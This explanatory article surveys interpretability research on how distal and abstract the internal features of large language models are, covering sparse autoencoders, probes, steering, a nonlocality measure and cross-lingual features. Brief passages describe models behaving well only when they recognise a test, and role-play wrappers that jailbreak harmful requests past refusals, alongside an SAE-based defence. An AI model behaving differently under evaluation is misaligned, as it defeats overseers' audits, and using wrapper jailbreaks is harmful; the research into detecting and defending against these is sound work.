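# Distality and abstraction of internal representations in large language models

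## What makes a representation distal or abstract?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and writes a continuation, one small piece at a time. Between reading and writing, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information, such as which word came last, what part of speech it is, and which city the passage concerns. Researchers call the patterns that carry this information internal representations, and the field of interpretability tries to find and decode them.

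The words "proximal" and "distal" come from the study of perception, where the proximal stimulus is the pattern of light on the retina and the distal stimulus is the object across the room that reflected it. A language model's input is the text it has just read, and its output is the next word. A representation close to either the input or the output is proximal, and one far from both is distal. How far models' representations get is an empirical question, but people can also disagree about it without at first noticing that they mean different things by "far".

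### One prompt, from tokens to scores

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which at the start encodes little more than which token stands there. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process information within one position. Neither kind overwrites the vector; each reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out some normalisation, the update at position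 $t$ is

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_t), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \mathrm{MLP}(h_t)$$

Attention at position $t$ can use earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

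The residual stream above the word "is" begins as roughly a copy of "is" and ends as a prediction of "Austin". Both ends are close to text by construction, so anything distal has to be in between. For this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced a chain of steps in the middle. Components that respond to "Dallas" activate components for Texas, the word "capital" activates components that favour naming a capital, and the two together favour "Austin". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A more direct path from the prompt to "Austin" runs alongside this chain.

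The middle layers of a network also represent many other things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later study from Anthropic, lists representations found in earlier work. They range from bookkeeping, such as the part of speech of the current word or the number of characters in a line, to desperation and the awareness of being in an evaluation.

### Features and the tools for finding them

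Looking for a representation of Texas in a single neuron mostly fails, because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the two hypotheses behind the usual alternative. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that they represent more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A feature is such a direction, or a unit of a learned dictionary that researchers take to stand for one property.

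**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are the most common way of building the dictionary. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds one number per feature, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises $\|\hat h-h\|^2+\alpha\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate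 Bridge. Another responded to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

The main attraction of an SAE is that it finds concepts without being told which ones to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts a researcher did not think to ask about, and that the disappointing results came from tasks where the concept was already known. But the dictionary is not a full inventory of what the model contains. It leaves some of the variance unexplained, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that the features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive. Retraining the SAE from a different random seed also changes some features, mostly rarely active ones according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The label on a feature is a guess, usually made by another language model, about what the texts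 that activate it most have in common. Templeton and colleagues could check that when the bridge feature activated strongly, the bridge was nearly always present in the input. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature activates whenever a text matches the label.

**Probes** start with a property the researcher chooses. The researcher labels examples of it and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the activations. Peng and colleagues review earlier work that used probes to find that a linear transformation of the model's vector for a word can recover its part of speech, or which noun a pronoun refers to. Probes are hard to beat on known concepts. The same review describes a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. This makes sense because an SAE's reconstruction holds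 less information than the original activations. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

**Steering** tests use. The researcher adds, removes or fixes a direction during a run and watches what happens to the output. One common version clamps a feature to a chosen strength:

$$h \mapsto h + (\gamma z^{\max} - h\cdot e)\,e$$

where $e$ is the feature's direction, $z^{\max}$ its typical peak activation and $\gamma$ the chosen multiple. Raising the bridge feature produced a chatbot that worked the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer. That is strong evidence that a direction affects behaviour, and much weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give a good example. Suppose steering on some feature reliably makes a model stop and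 reconsider its reasoning. The feature may detect uncertainty. It may also do nothing but raise the probability of the token "Wait", after which the reconsidering follows by itself. The steering result is the same in both cases. Effects also shift with context: *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases where steering worked against the intended direction, and others where the effect did not match the texts that activate the feature.

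**Activation patching** is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, the difference between the two activations has a causal effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to identify the features that stood for California. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not explain this result, so the Texas step is real. Swapping in places that are not US states required a stronger intervention, which may mean that their features fit the model's mechanism less well. Patching can't reveal the full content of an activation because it tests only the contrast between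 the chosen runs. The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Distance from the input, distance from the output, and the world

With these tools, one can ask whether a given feature is distal, and the question has at least three answers.

Input-side distance is how little a representation depends on particular tokens or wording, and how much context it draws on. Lin and colleagues found clear examples near both ends of this scale in a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The activation of a feature that responds to the name "Robert" depends almost entirely on one token, while the activation of a feature that responds to epistemic hedging (marking a statement as uncertain) depends on tokens scattered across the preceding passage. A feature's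 label is not enough to tell which kind it is. Lin and colleagues describe how two features could both be labelled "beauty" while one fires on the word itself and the other on the description of a beautiful scene, which takes a whole span of text to recognise.

Output-side distance is how far a representation's effect lies from the next token. The distance can be in position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a planned rhyme word such as "rabbit" can be active at the line break, before the model has written any of the line that ends in that word. The distance can also be in steps. The Texas features and the features that favour saying "Austin" both contribute to the same next token, but the Texas features act earlier in the chain.

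Features that track what the model reads often have little effect on what it writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) projected each feature's direction through the model's unembedding to find the tokens it favours, then used those tokens to compute two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens match the text on which the feature activates, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while features with high input scores were fairly useless for it, even when they looked relevant to the concept in question.

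A feature that matches no token is not necessarily a high-level concept. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature may steer attention in a precise way, changing what a position searches for or how strongly later positions attend to it, without corresponding to a recognisable token on either side. Such a feature is far from text in one sense, but its role is closer to routing information than to representing a concept.

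World-directed content, which is about things outside text rather than patterns of words, is a separate issue. The Texas features may have such content, since Texas is a place, but they could instead encode only how the string "Texas" occurs with strings like "Dallas" and "Austin". Measuring the features' distance from the input or the output does not settle which. That requires a theory of what gives a representation its content, and philosophers have several.

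Finally, a representation is abstract if it stays the same across many different concrete inputs that share a meaning or a relation. Abstraction differs from distance. The planned "rabbit" feature affects the output a whole line later, yet it represents a single word, about as concrete as "Robert". A feature that really tracks hedging has to be abstract, because writers can hedge in many ways that share no vocabulary, but it need not have an effect far downstream. Abstraction also differs from world-directed content. In the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for words that rhyme with "it". These features are somewhat abstract, because they group words that have only a sound in common, but they concern only language. The bridge feature concerns one object in San Francisco, so by that measure it is less abstract than the transit feature, which covers ferries and wormholes.

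### An argument about "distal mental states"

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows what happens when people conflate these senses. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argued that readers care less about words than about the mental elements that produced them, and that language models, as of 2025, produce text without such elements. A commenter objected that simply interacting with the models seems to contradict this.

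In the thread under *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, one respondent saw no strong reason to deny language models the mental states that humans use to "proximally perform" tasks like using grammar, choosing between synonyms, or stating that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. The respondent thought the models lack "the distal mental states, which matter much more".

Two respondents then used "distal" in different ways. One used it to mean remote from text, arguing that models do learn deep abstractions of reality but mostly cannot put them into words because they lie so far from tokens, much as people have limited access to their own thinking. The other used it to mean "minimally world directed" and returned to the Baghdad example, arguing that if a model's concepts of Baghdad and Iraq are rich enough to include the city's architecture and the country's history, then the fact already refers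 to the real Baghdad. This respondent was surprised that anyone would credit a model with the fact but not with the distal state.

Two people had thus used the same piece of knowledge as an example, one as a standard example of the proximal and the other as an example of the distal. The first writer then explained that "distal" had meant the deeper mental algorithms that generate concepts, the kind that novel science needs. After that, the person who had asked about Baghdad no longer saw a substantive disagreement over the word, though they remained more optimistic about what larger models would achieve.

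Interpretability experiments can test some of these claims much better than others. They can directly test whether a model has representations remote from tokens, and the Texas swap is a small piece of evidence that it does. Whether those representations are about the world is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. The first writer's claim is the hardest to test this way because it concerns a process that makes new concepts. A list of the concepts a model already has, however remote from text, does not show how the model acquired them or whether it could form more.

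### Why the distance matters

Much of the interest in reading a model's internals comes from safety. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The auditor needs a feature that represents the situation rather than the word "test", and that is active whether or not any telltale word appears. The auditor also needs evidence that this feature changes what the model does. The same requirements apply to features for plans and goals. Methods that find only features tied to nearby tokens can describe how a model processes its text without identifying its plans or goals.

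Many of the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may track particular tokens rather than abstract concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise SAEs for often returning features such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence or the full stop at the end of one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features ranked most likely to represent reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens.

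Bhalla and colleagues think this shallowness more plausibly comes from the method than from the models, since a standard SAE treats every token as an independent sample and ignores the fact that a topic persists from one word to the next. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes a similar argument. To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with an added term that rewards part of the dictionary for staying steady across neighbouring tokens. On two small models, those features grouped exam questions by subject far better than the features of ordinary SAEs did. The added term explains why the features were steady, but the training included no subject labels and used activations from the same models. The information about subject matter was therefore already in the activations, and the ordinary dictionaries had represented it poorly. If a search through an ordinary dictionary finds no plan or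 goal, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

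## How is the abstraction of a feature measured?

Steering alone does not show how abstract a feature is, since a feature that makes a model backtrack when amplified may only promote the token "Wait". A label such as "uncertainty" does not help much either, because of how researchers check labels.

After a language model labels a feature, a second model usually tests the label. The second model sees only the label and a mixed batch of texts, and guesses which texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these guesses gives the feature's automated interpretability score. A high score means that the label fits, which can be true even of a trivial feature. For example, "the word 'the'" would be a near-perfect label for a feature that fires on "the".

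A label can also fit a feature's examples and still be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this by having a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counting how many of the new texts activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of 0.9 or more. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain this, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A feature labeled "harmful requests" may therefore represent a narrower pattern that many harmful requests lack.

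The problem could be worse among features that depend on a lot of context. Tian and colleagues cut each feature's examples to about 20 tokens and discarded any feature that stopped responding. This step and a filter for rare features removed about four fifths of their sample, presumably including many features that need a whole passage to activate.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

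Label scores can be high even for untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a copy cannot predict text, and there is no reason to expect it to represent anything that takes learning, such as uncertainty. Yet in many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so the vectors did not identify the words.

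The control suggests that a feature can score well even if it only registers which word came in. A random network scrambles its input consistently, so the word "ferry" leaves a recognisable trace wherever it appears. An SAE can recover that trace, and a language model can then describe it correctly.

Heap and colleagues found evidence for this with a rough measure of abstraction. For each feature, they added up its activation on each distinct token across its top examples, then calculated the entropy of those totals, which measures how evenly the activation is spread across tokens. A feature that fires only on "ferry" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the random copies, this token entropy tended to be low, meaning most features fired on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, it was higher and grew with depth.

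A feature with high token entropy, meaning its activation is spread over many tokens, may track a concept or nothing at all. The control with fresh random vectors had consistently high entropy even though it has no stable words to represent. Heap and colleagues do not present token entropy as a direct measure of abstraction. They argue that a good average label score cannot show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing.

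Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary. In the mildest version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training adjust it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. The resulting features had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Some labels sounded abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The constrained dictionary also matched the ordinary one on a causal editing test (0.73 against 0.72). An edit in that test succeeds if, for example, it changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. High scores for labelling and editing therefore do not show that a dictionary has found the units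 the model uses.

These dictionaries were less random than they sound, though. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any other direction. The part of the SAE that determines when each feature fires also trained freely. With that part frozen at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. The underlying model was also trained, and if its activations already group kind words together, even a crude dictionary can pick up the group. The abstract labels are therefore weak evidence of the dictionary's quality, though they may reflect something about the model.

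### Injecting words and rewriting sentences

A more direct test of a feature is to change the text and see whether the activation depends on the words or the meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes tests like this on candidate "reasoning" features. For each SAE, the researchers picked the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. A feature could be selected because it represents reasoning, or because it responds to words like "wait" and "therefore", which are common in reasoning.

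**Token injection** looks for false alarms. The researchers listed the tokens that activate a feature most, inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text, and compared the feature's activation with its activation on unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting short phrases. For each feature they kept the largest effect, expressed as Cohen's $d$:

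$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}}-\bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the two groups, so a $d$ of 1 means the average rose by one standard deviation. The researchers called a feature token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was from 0.5 up to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was from 0.2 up to 0.5. They called the remaining features context-dependent. The table gives the number of features in each class for four models. The researchers chose the candidate features using 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning.

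| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a weak effect. Chance probably explains few of these, because with 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors. But the size of the effect varied widely. In the two Gemma-2 models the average $d$ was below 0.3, while in Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 it was 1.41 on the same mathematics problems. The two model families came with different SAEs, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the SAEs account for the difference.

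A feature that responds to injected words is not necessarily lexical. A detector of reasoning could reasonably respond a little to "therefore", because the word is evidence of reasoning. There is stronger evidence that a feature is lexical when a few words injected into an unrelated passage activate it as much as real reasoning does. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, injection raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a minority of strong responses probably accounts for much of the match between the means.

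The second test adds **paraphrases** to find misses. It covered features that the injection test had classified as context-dependent. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample over up to ten rounds. The first was text that contains no reasoning but should still activate the feature. It counted as a false alarm if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of one of the feature's top examples, with the same meaning but different wording. It counted as a miss if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested was classified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither was any of 117 features from three other models.

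One of these features responded strongly to a passage that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It did not respond to a paraphrase that described the same subtraction impersonally. It did respond to an account of someone who "comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee and then "thoroughly" organised some cables. The feature seems to respond to first-person narration with many adverbs.

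Other cases are less clear. A second feature responded to a multiplication done in separate stages and also to instructions for packing china, with the plates wrapped separately and the cups cushioned one by one. The study counts the response to the china instructions as a false alarm because packing is not reasoning. But a feature that represents splitting a task into separate parts, whether the task is arithmetic or packing, would be fairly abstract, even if "reasoning" is the wrong name for it. The feature did not respond to a paraphrase of the multiplication passage, but the paraphrase both changed the wording and dropped the separate steps, so either change could explain the result. The tests therefore give better support for the conclusion that none of these is a reasoning feature than for the conclusion that none is abstract. An adversarial search of up to ten rounds is also a severe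 test that few detectors of any kind would pass.

The same study gives a possible reason why an SAE might capture cue words rather than reasoning, even if the model represents reasoning well. Suppose reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the presence of "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies from case to case and so spreads over many directions. In the simplest case, where the SAE's directions are at right angles and the sparsity penalty has strength $\lambda$, the SAE shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

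If $\lambda/2=0.2$ and both parts have size 1, the cue survives with a coefficient of 0.8. If the reasoning spreads randomly over 100 directions, a typical coefficient is only 0.1. Fewer than 5% of these coefficients exceed the threshold, and the SAE keeps about 1% of the reasoning part's squared size, compared with 64% for the cue. Real SAEs learn their directions during training, and the study presents the calculation as a motivation rather than a description of that process. If the calculation is roughly right, the failure of individual features to track reasoning is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the information could be spread across many features.

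### Feature nonlocality

Both tests depend on carefully chosen texts, and the second also needs a language model to write and judge them. Lin and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither. Feature nonlocality (FNL) measures how widely a feature's activation depends on the tokens before it. For a feature $a$ that fires at position $T$, the calculation is

$$J_a(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial x_t}\right\|^2,\qquad p_a(t)=\frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'}J_a(t')},\qquad H_a=-\sum_t p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t)$$

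The first expression uses the gradient of the feature's activation $z_a(T)$ with respect to the embedding $x_t$, the input vector for the token at position $t$. The gradient shows how a tiny change in the embedding would change the activation, and its squared length is the token's influence $J_a(t)$. The second expression turns these influences into shares that add up to 1. The third is the entropy of the shares. Heap and colleagues also used entropy, but to measure spread over the vocabulary rather than over positions in one passage.

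If a single token has all the influence, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If eight tokens share the influence equally, each has a share of 1/8, and the entropy is $8\times\tfrac18\times\log_2 8=3$ bits. With 32 tokens it is 5 bits. If the influence is uneven, with one token having half and 32 others sharing the rest equally, the entropy is 3.5 bits, about the same as for an even spread over 11 tokens. Lin and colleagues used a window of 128 tokens for most measurements, which allows a maximum of 7 bits. They averaged over the 32 passages that activated the feature most.

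In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the "Robert" feature from the previous section has an abstraction of about 1 bit, as if it depended equally on two tokens. A feature for words that introduce relative clauses has 3.2 bits, equivalent to about nine tokens, and the feature for hedging has 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32 tokens.

Features with almost the same label can have very different nonlocality values. Lin and colleagues list 3.2 bits for a feature labelled "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty" and 1.4 bits for one labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", though both labels are close to that of the hedging feature. Two other features share the label "references to specific individuals or names" but have values of 4.8 and 3.6 bits. Features that write to the residual stream in similar directions tend to have similar nonlocality, even when their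 labels are unrelated. One of the features closest in direction to the "Robert" feature has a label about smoking and health and a value of 1.8 bits.

A measure like this is useful only if it describes the feature and not just the texts used to measure it. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality separately on encyclopaedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code, then compared the rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 at layer 5 and from 0.71 to 0.73 at layer 20. Averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.40 to 0.61 in Llama-3-8B. Measurement noise explains part of the shortfall, but the Llama figures still reached only 0.53 to 0.67 after correction for noise, so a feature's nonlocality in that model depends substantially on the type of text.

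Lin and colleagues then compared nonlocality with token injection. They reran the injection test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and nearly reproduced the published counts. Features with higher nonlocality responded less to injected tokens, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 across four layers. When one context-dependent and one token-driven feature were picked at random, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time.

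They also built a paraphrase test that gives each feature a score instead of a verdict. It compares the activation on the original text with the activation on a paraphrase and on a shuffled version that keeps the tokens but destroys their order. For the paraphrase, the share of activation that survives is

$$R_{\text{para}}=\frac{z_{\text{para}}-z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}}-z_{\text{base}}}$$

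where $z_{\text{base}}$ is the activation on an unrelated text. The score is the median of $R_{\text{para}}$ minus the median of the same quantity for the shuffled text. A feature that keeps 70% of its activation under paraphrase and 40% under shuffling scores 0.3, and a feature that depends on particular words in any order scores below zero. Nonlocality correlated with this score too, but only weakly, at 0.27 over 96 features.

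These results support using nonlocality as a rough guide to a feature's type, but not to classify individual features. At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to even spreads over about 21 and 26 tokens. Features that a few injected words can activate still draw on a good deal of context when they fire in natural text. No fixed number of bits marks the point above which a feature counts as abstract, because the values depend on conventions such as how the first token in the window is handled.

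### What a set of jailbreak features responds to

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a template such as a role-play. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) built a defence from SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They gave the model each harmful request with and without a template, and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the request itself. They then ranked the features that differed consistently between the two versions. At run time, the defence shifts the top features in the direction of the request without the template, which the model tends to refuse. Across four models and 13 attacks, the method traded off safety against usefulness at least as well as methods that steer the raw activations. It also worked on kinds of attack that were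 not used to choose the features.

To check whether the chosen features recognise harmful intent, which the wrapper hides and the steering restores, Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was not among the original four models. Of the 25 features selected, 21 had a nonlocality of zero and fired almost exclusively on the first token of the bare request. A wrapper moves the request away from the start of the prompt, so these features stop firing whatever the request is about. Assogba and colleagues' filter against side effects of the templates drops any feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, but it did not remove these positional features.

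Lin and colleagues then steered the model with each group separately and measured how often it resisted 404 harmful requests, both on their own and inside a wrapper they had not used to select the features. They also steered with random directions at two strengths, one matching the positional features and one matching the full set.

| Steering | Safe, with wrapper | Safe, bare request |
|---|---|---|
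| None | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| 21 positional features | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| 4 remaining features | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| Random direction, strength of the 21 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| Random direction, strength of all 25 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

Essentially all of the improvement comes from the positional features, and none comes from the four that respond to content. A random push as strong as the full set achieves about 70% of the full set's improvement, so part of the benefit seems to come from simply disturbing the model. It is still unexplained why a signal for the start of the text should restore refusals. The signal may make later layers process a wrapped request as if it opened the prompt, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

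The audit shows that a successful intervention can reveal little about what a feature represents. It is weaker evidence about the merits of nonlocality, because a feature that fires on the first token has only one token to depend on, so its score there must be zero. Listing where each feature fires would have exposed the same problem. The audit also covers only one model and 25 features, while Assogba and colleagues found that effective defence often takes tens to hundreds of features. It is not known whether their own four models relied on positional features.

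Lin and colleagues also tried using nonlocality to choose features for steering. They amplified features at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.1% when they amplified the top fifth of the dictionary by nonlocality, to 90.3% with the bottom fifth, and to 90.1% with a random fifth. Most of the gain therefore came from amplifying many features at once, whichever they were, and only about one point came from choosing those with high nonlocality.

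Even this result did not carry over to the other two models. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 20 with high-nonlocality features lowered accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 44.0% to 42.4%, while random features lowered it to 43.7%. In Qwen3-8B, no choice of features made a difference of more than 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues note that the unsteered DeepSeek model, unlike the other two, sometimes degenerates while generating text, so the steering may mainly have prevented this. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not expect nonlocality to predict in general which features are good for steering.

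### Does wide reach mean abstraction?

Nonlocality measures how much context a feature draws on, which is only one part of input-side distance. High nonlocality plausibly indicates abstraction, because a text can convey many concepts without naming them. For example, of the two imagined "beauty" features in the previous section, the one that recognises a described scene has to combine evidence from many tokens. But a feature can draw on a lot of context without being abstract, and an abstract feature can draw on only a little.

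A feature can depend on a lot of text and still be concrete. When a model copies a long passage word for word, a feature involved in the copying might match dozens of earlier tokens just to supply the next word. It would be highly nonlocal, but useless if the wording changed. A count of the characters in a line presumably depends on every token since the line break, but it represents only layout.

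An abstract feature can also depend on very little context. If the single word "ferry" is enough to activate Claude 3 Sonnet's transit feature in one text and "tunnel" in another, the feature's nonlocality could be close to zero in both, although it groups things whose names have nothing in common. Nonlocality doesn't capture this kind of abstraction because it is computed for each passage separately and then averaged, without comparing the influential tokens across passages. The token entropy of Heap and colleagues does compare tokens across passages, so it could identify the transit feature as abstract, but it doesn't measure how much context each activation needs.

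Entropy also tracks how many tokens matter, not how far away they are, so the name "nonlocality" is slightly misleading. Eight equally influential tokens give 3 bits whether they are next to each other or scattered over a page. A feature that depends entirely on one name a hundred tokens back has a nonlocality of zero, the same as a feature that depends only on the current word.

Nonlocality also doesn't show whether the feature that induces backtracking does more than promote the word "Wait", because it measures how a feature depends on the input, not how it affects the output. A feature could respond to a whole paragraph of doubtful argument and have no effect except to make "Wait" more likely. It would then be distal from the input and proximal to the output. One way to test this is to amplify the feature while preventing the model from writing "Wait" or any close substitute. If the model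 still went back over its argument, the feature would be doing more than promoting a word.

If abstraction is defined as sameness across different concrete inputs, varying the input while keeping its meaning fixed should measure it more directly than any entropy does. The paraphrase tests do this within English, but a paraphrase often shares words with the original. Translating the input into another language or script removes most of that overlap.

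## Do features survive a change of wording, language or format?

A perfectly abstract representation would not change at all when only the wording, language or format of the input did. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write the ideal as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)\quad\text{for every } t\in\mathcal{T}$$

where $x$ is an input that expresses a concept, $f(x)$ is the model's representation of it, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes that preserve the concept, such as translating the text or turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. Exact equality is too much to expect, so researchers usually ask whether matching inputs have more similar representations than unrelated ones. The answer depends on which changes are in $\mathcal{T}$, because a representation can survive one kind of change and not another.

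### Languages, code, images and sound

In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

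Another feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on divisions by zero, so it detected more than typos in code. When the researchers strongly activated it on correct code, the model made up an error message. These hand-picked examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

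Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model brings different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, and named the hypothesis after a neuroscience theory about a brain region that integrates information from the different senses. They ran 5,260 pairs of translated English and Chinese sentences through four models and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at the last token. Because unrelated sentences can also have similar vectors, they subtracted the average similarity for mismatched pairs. Translations were significantly more similar than mismatched sentences, but only in the middle layers. Images and their captions were also more similar than mismatched pairs, by a smaller margin, and so were sounds and their labels.

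They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to a middle layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, layers 17 to 31 favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, favoured Chinese tokens when it processed English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, favoured no language, but its vectors for a sentence and its translation were still similar. A shared space therefore does not seem to require a dominant language, though having one makes the space easier to interpret. The logit lens gave similar results on arithmetic expressions and code. For example, at the commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured the word "and" over the actual next token.

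Similar vectors could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. Their results varied a lot in strength:

| Input | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", or the reverse | Small shifts in sentiment in the intended direction |
| Python calls of the form `range(end)` | Add the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" | Up to 67% became `range(0, end)` |
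| Images with two colours | Replace one colour's states with the vector for a third colour word | Over 80% correct answers, at the best layer |
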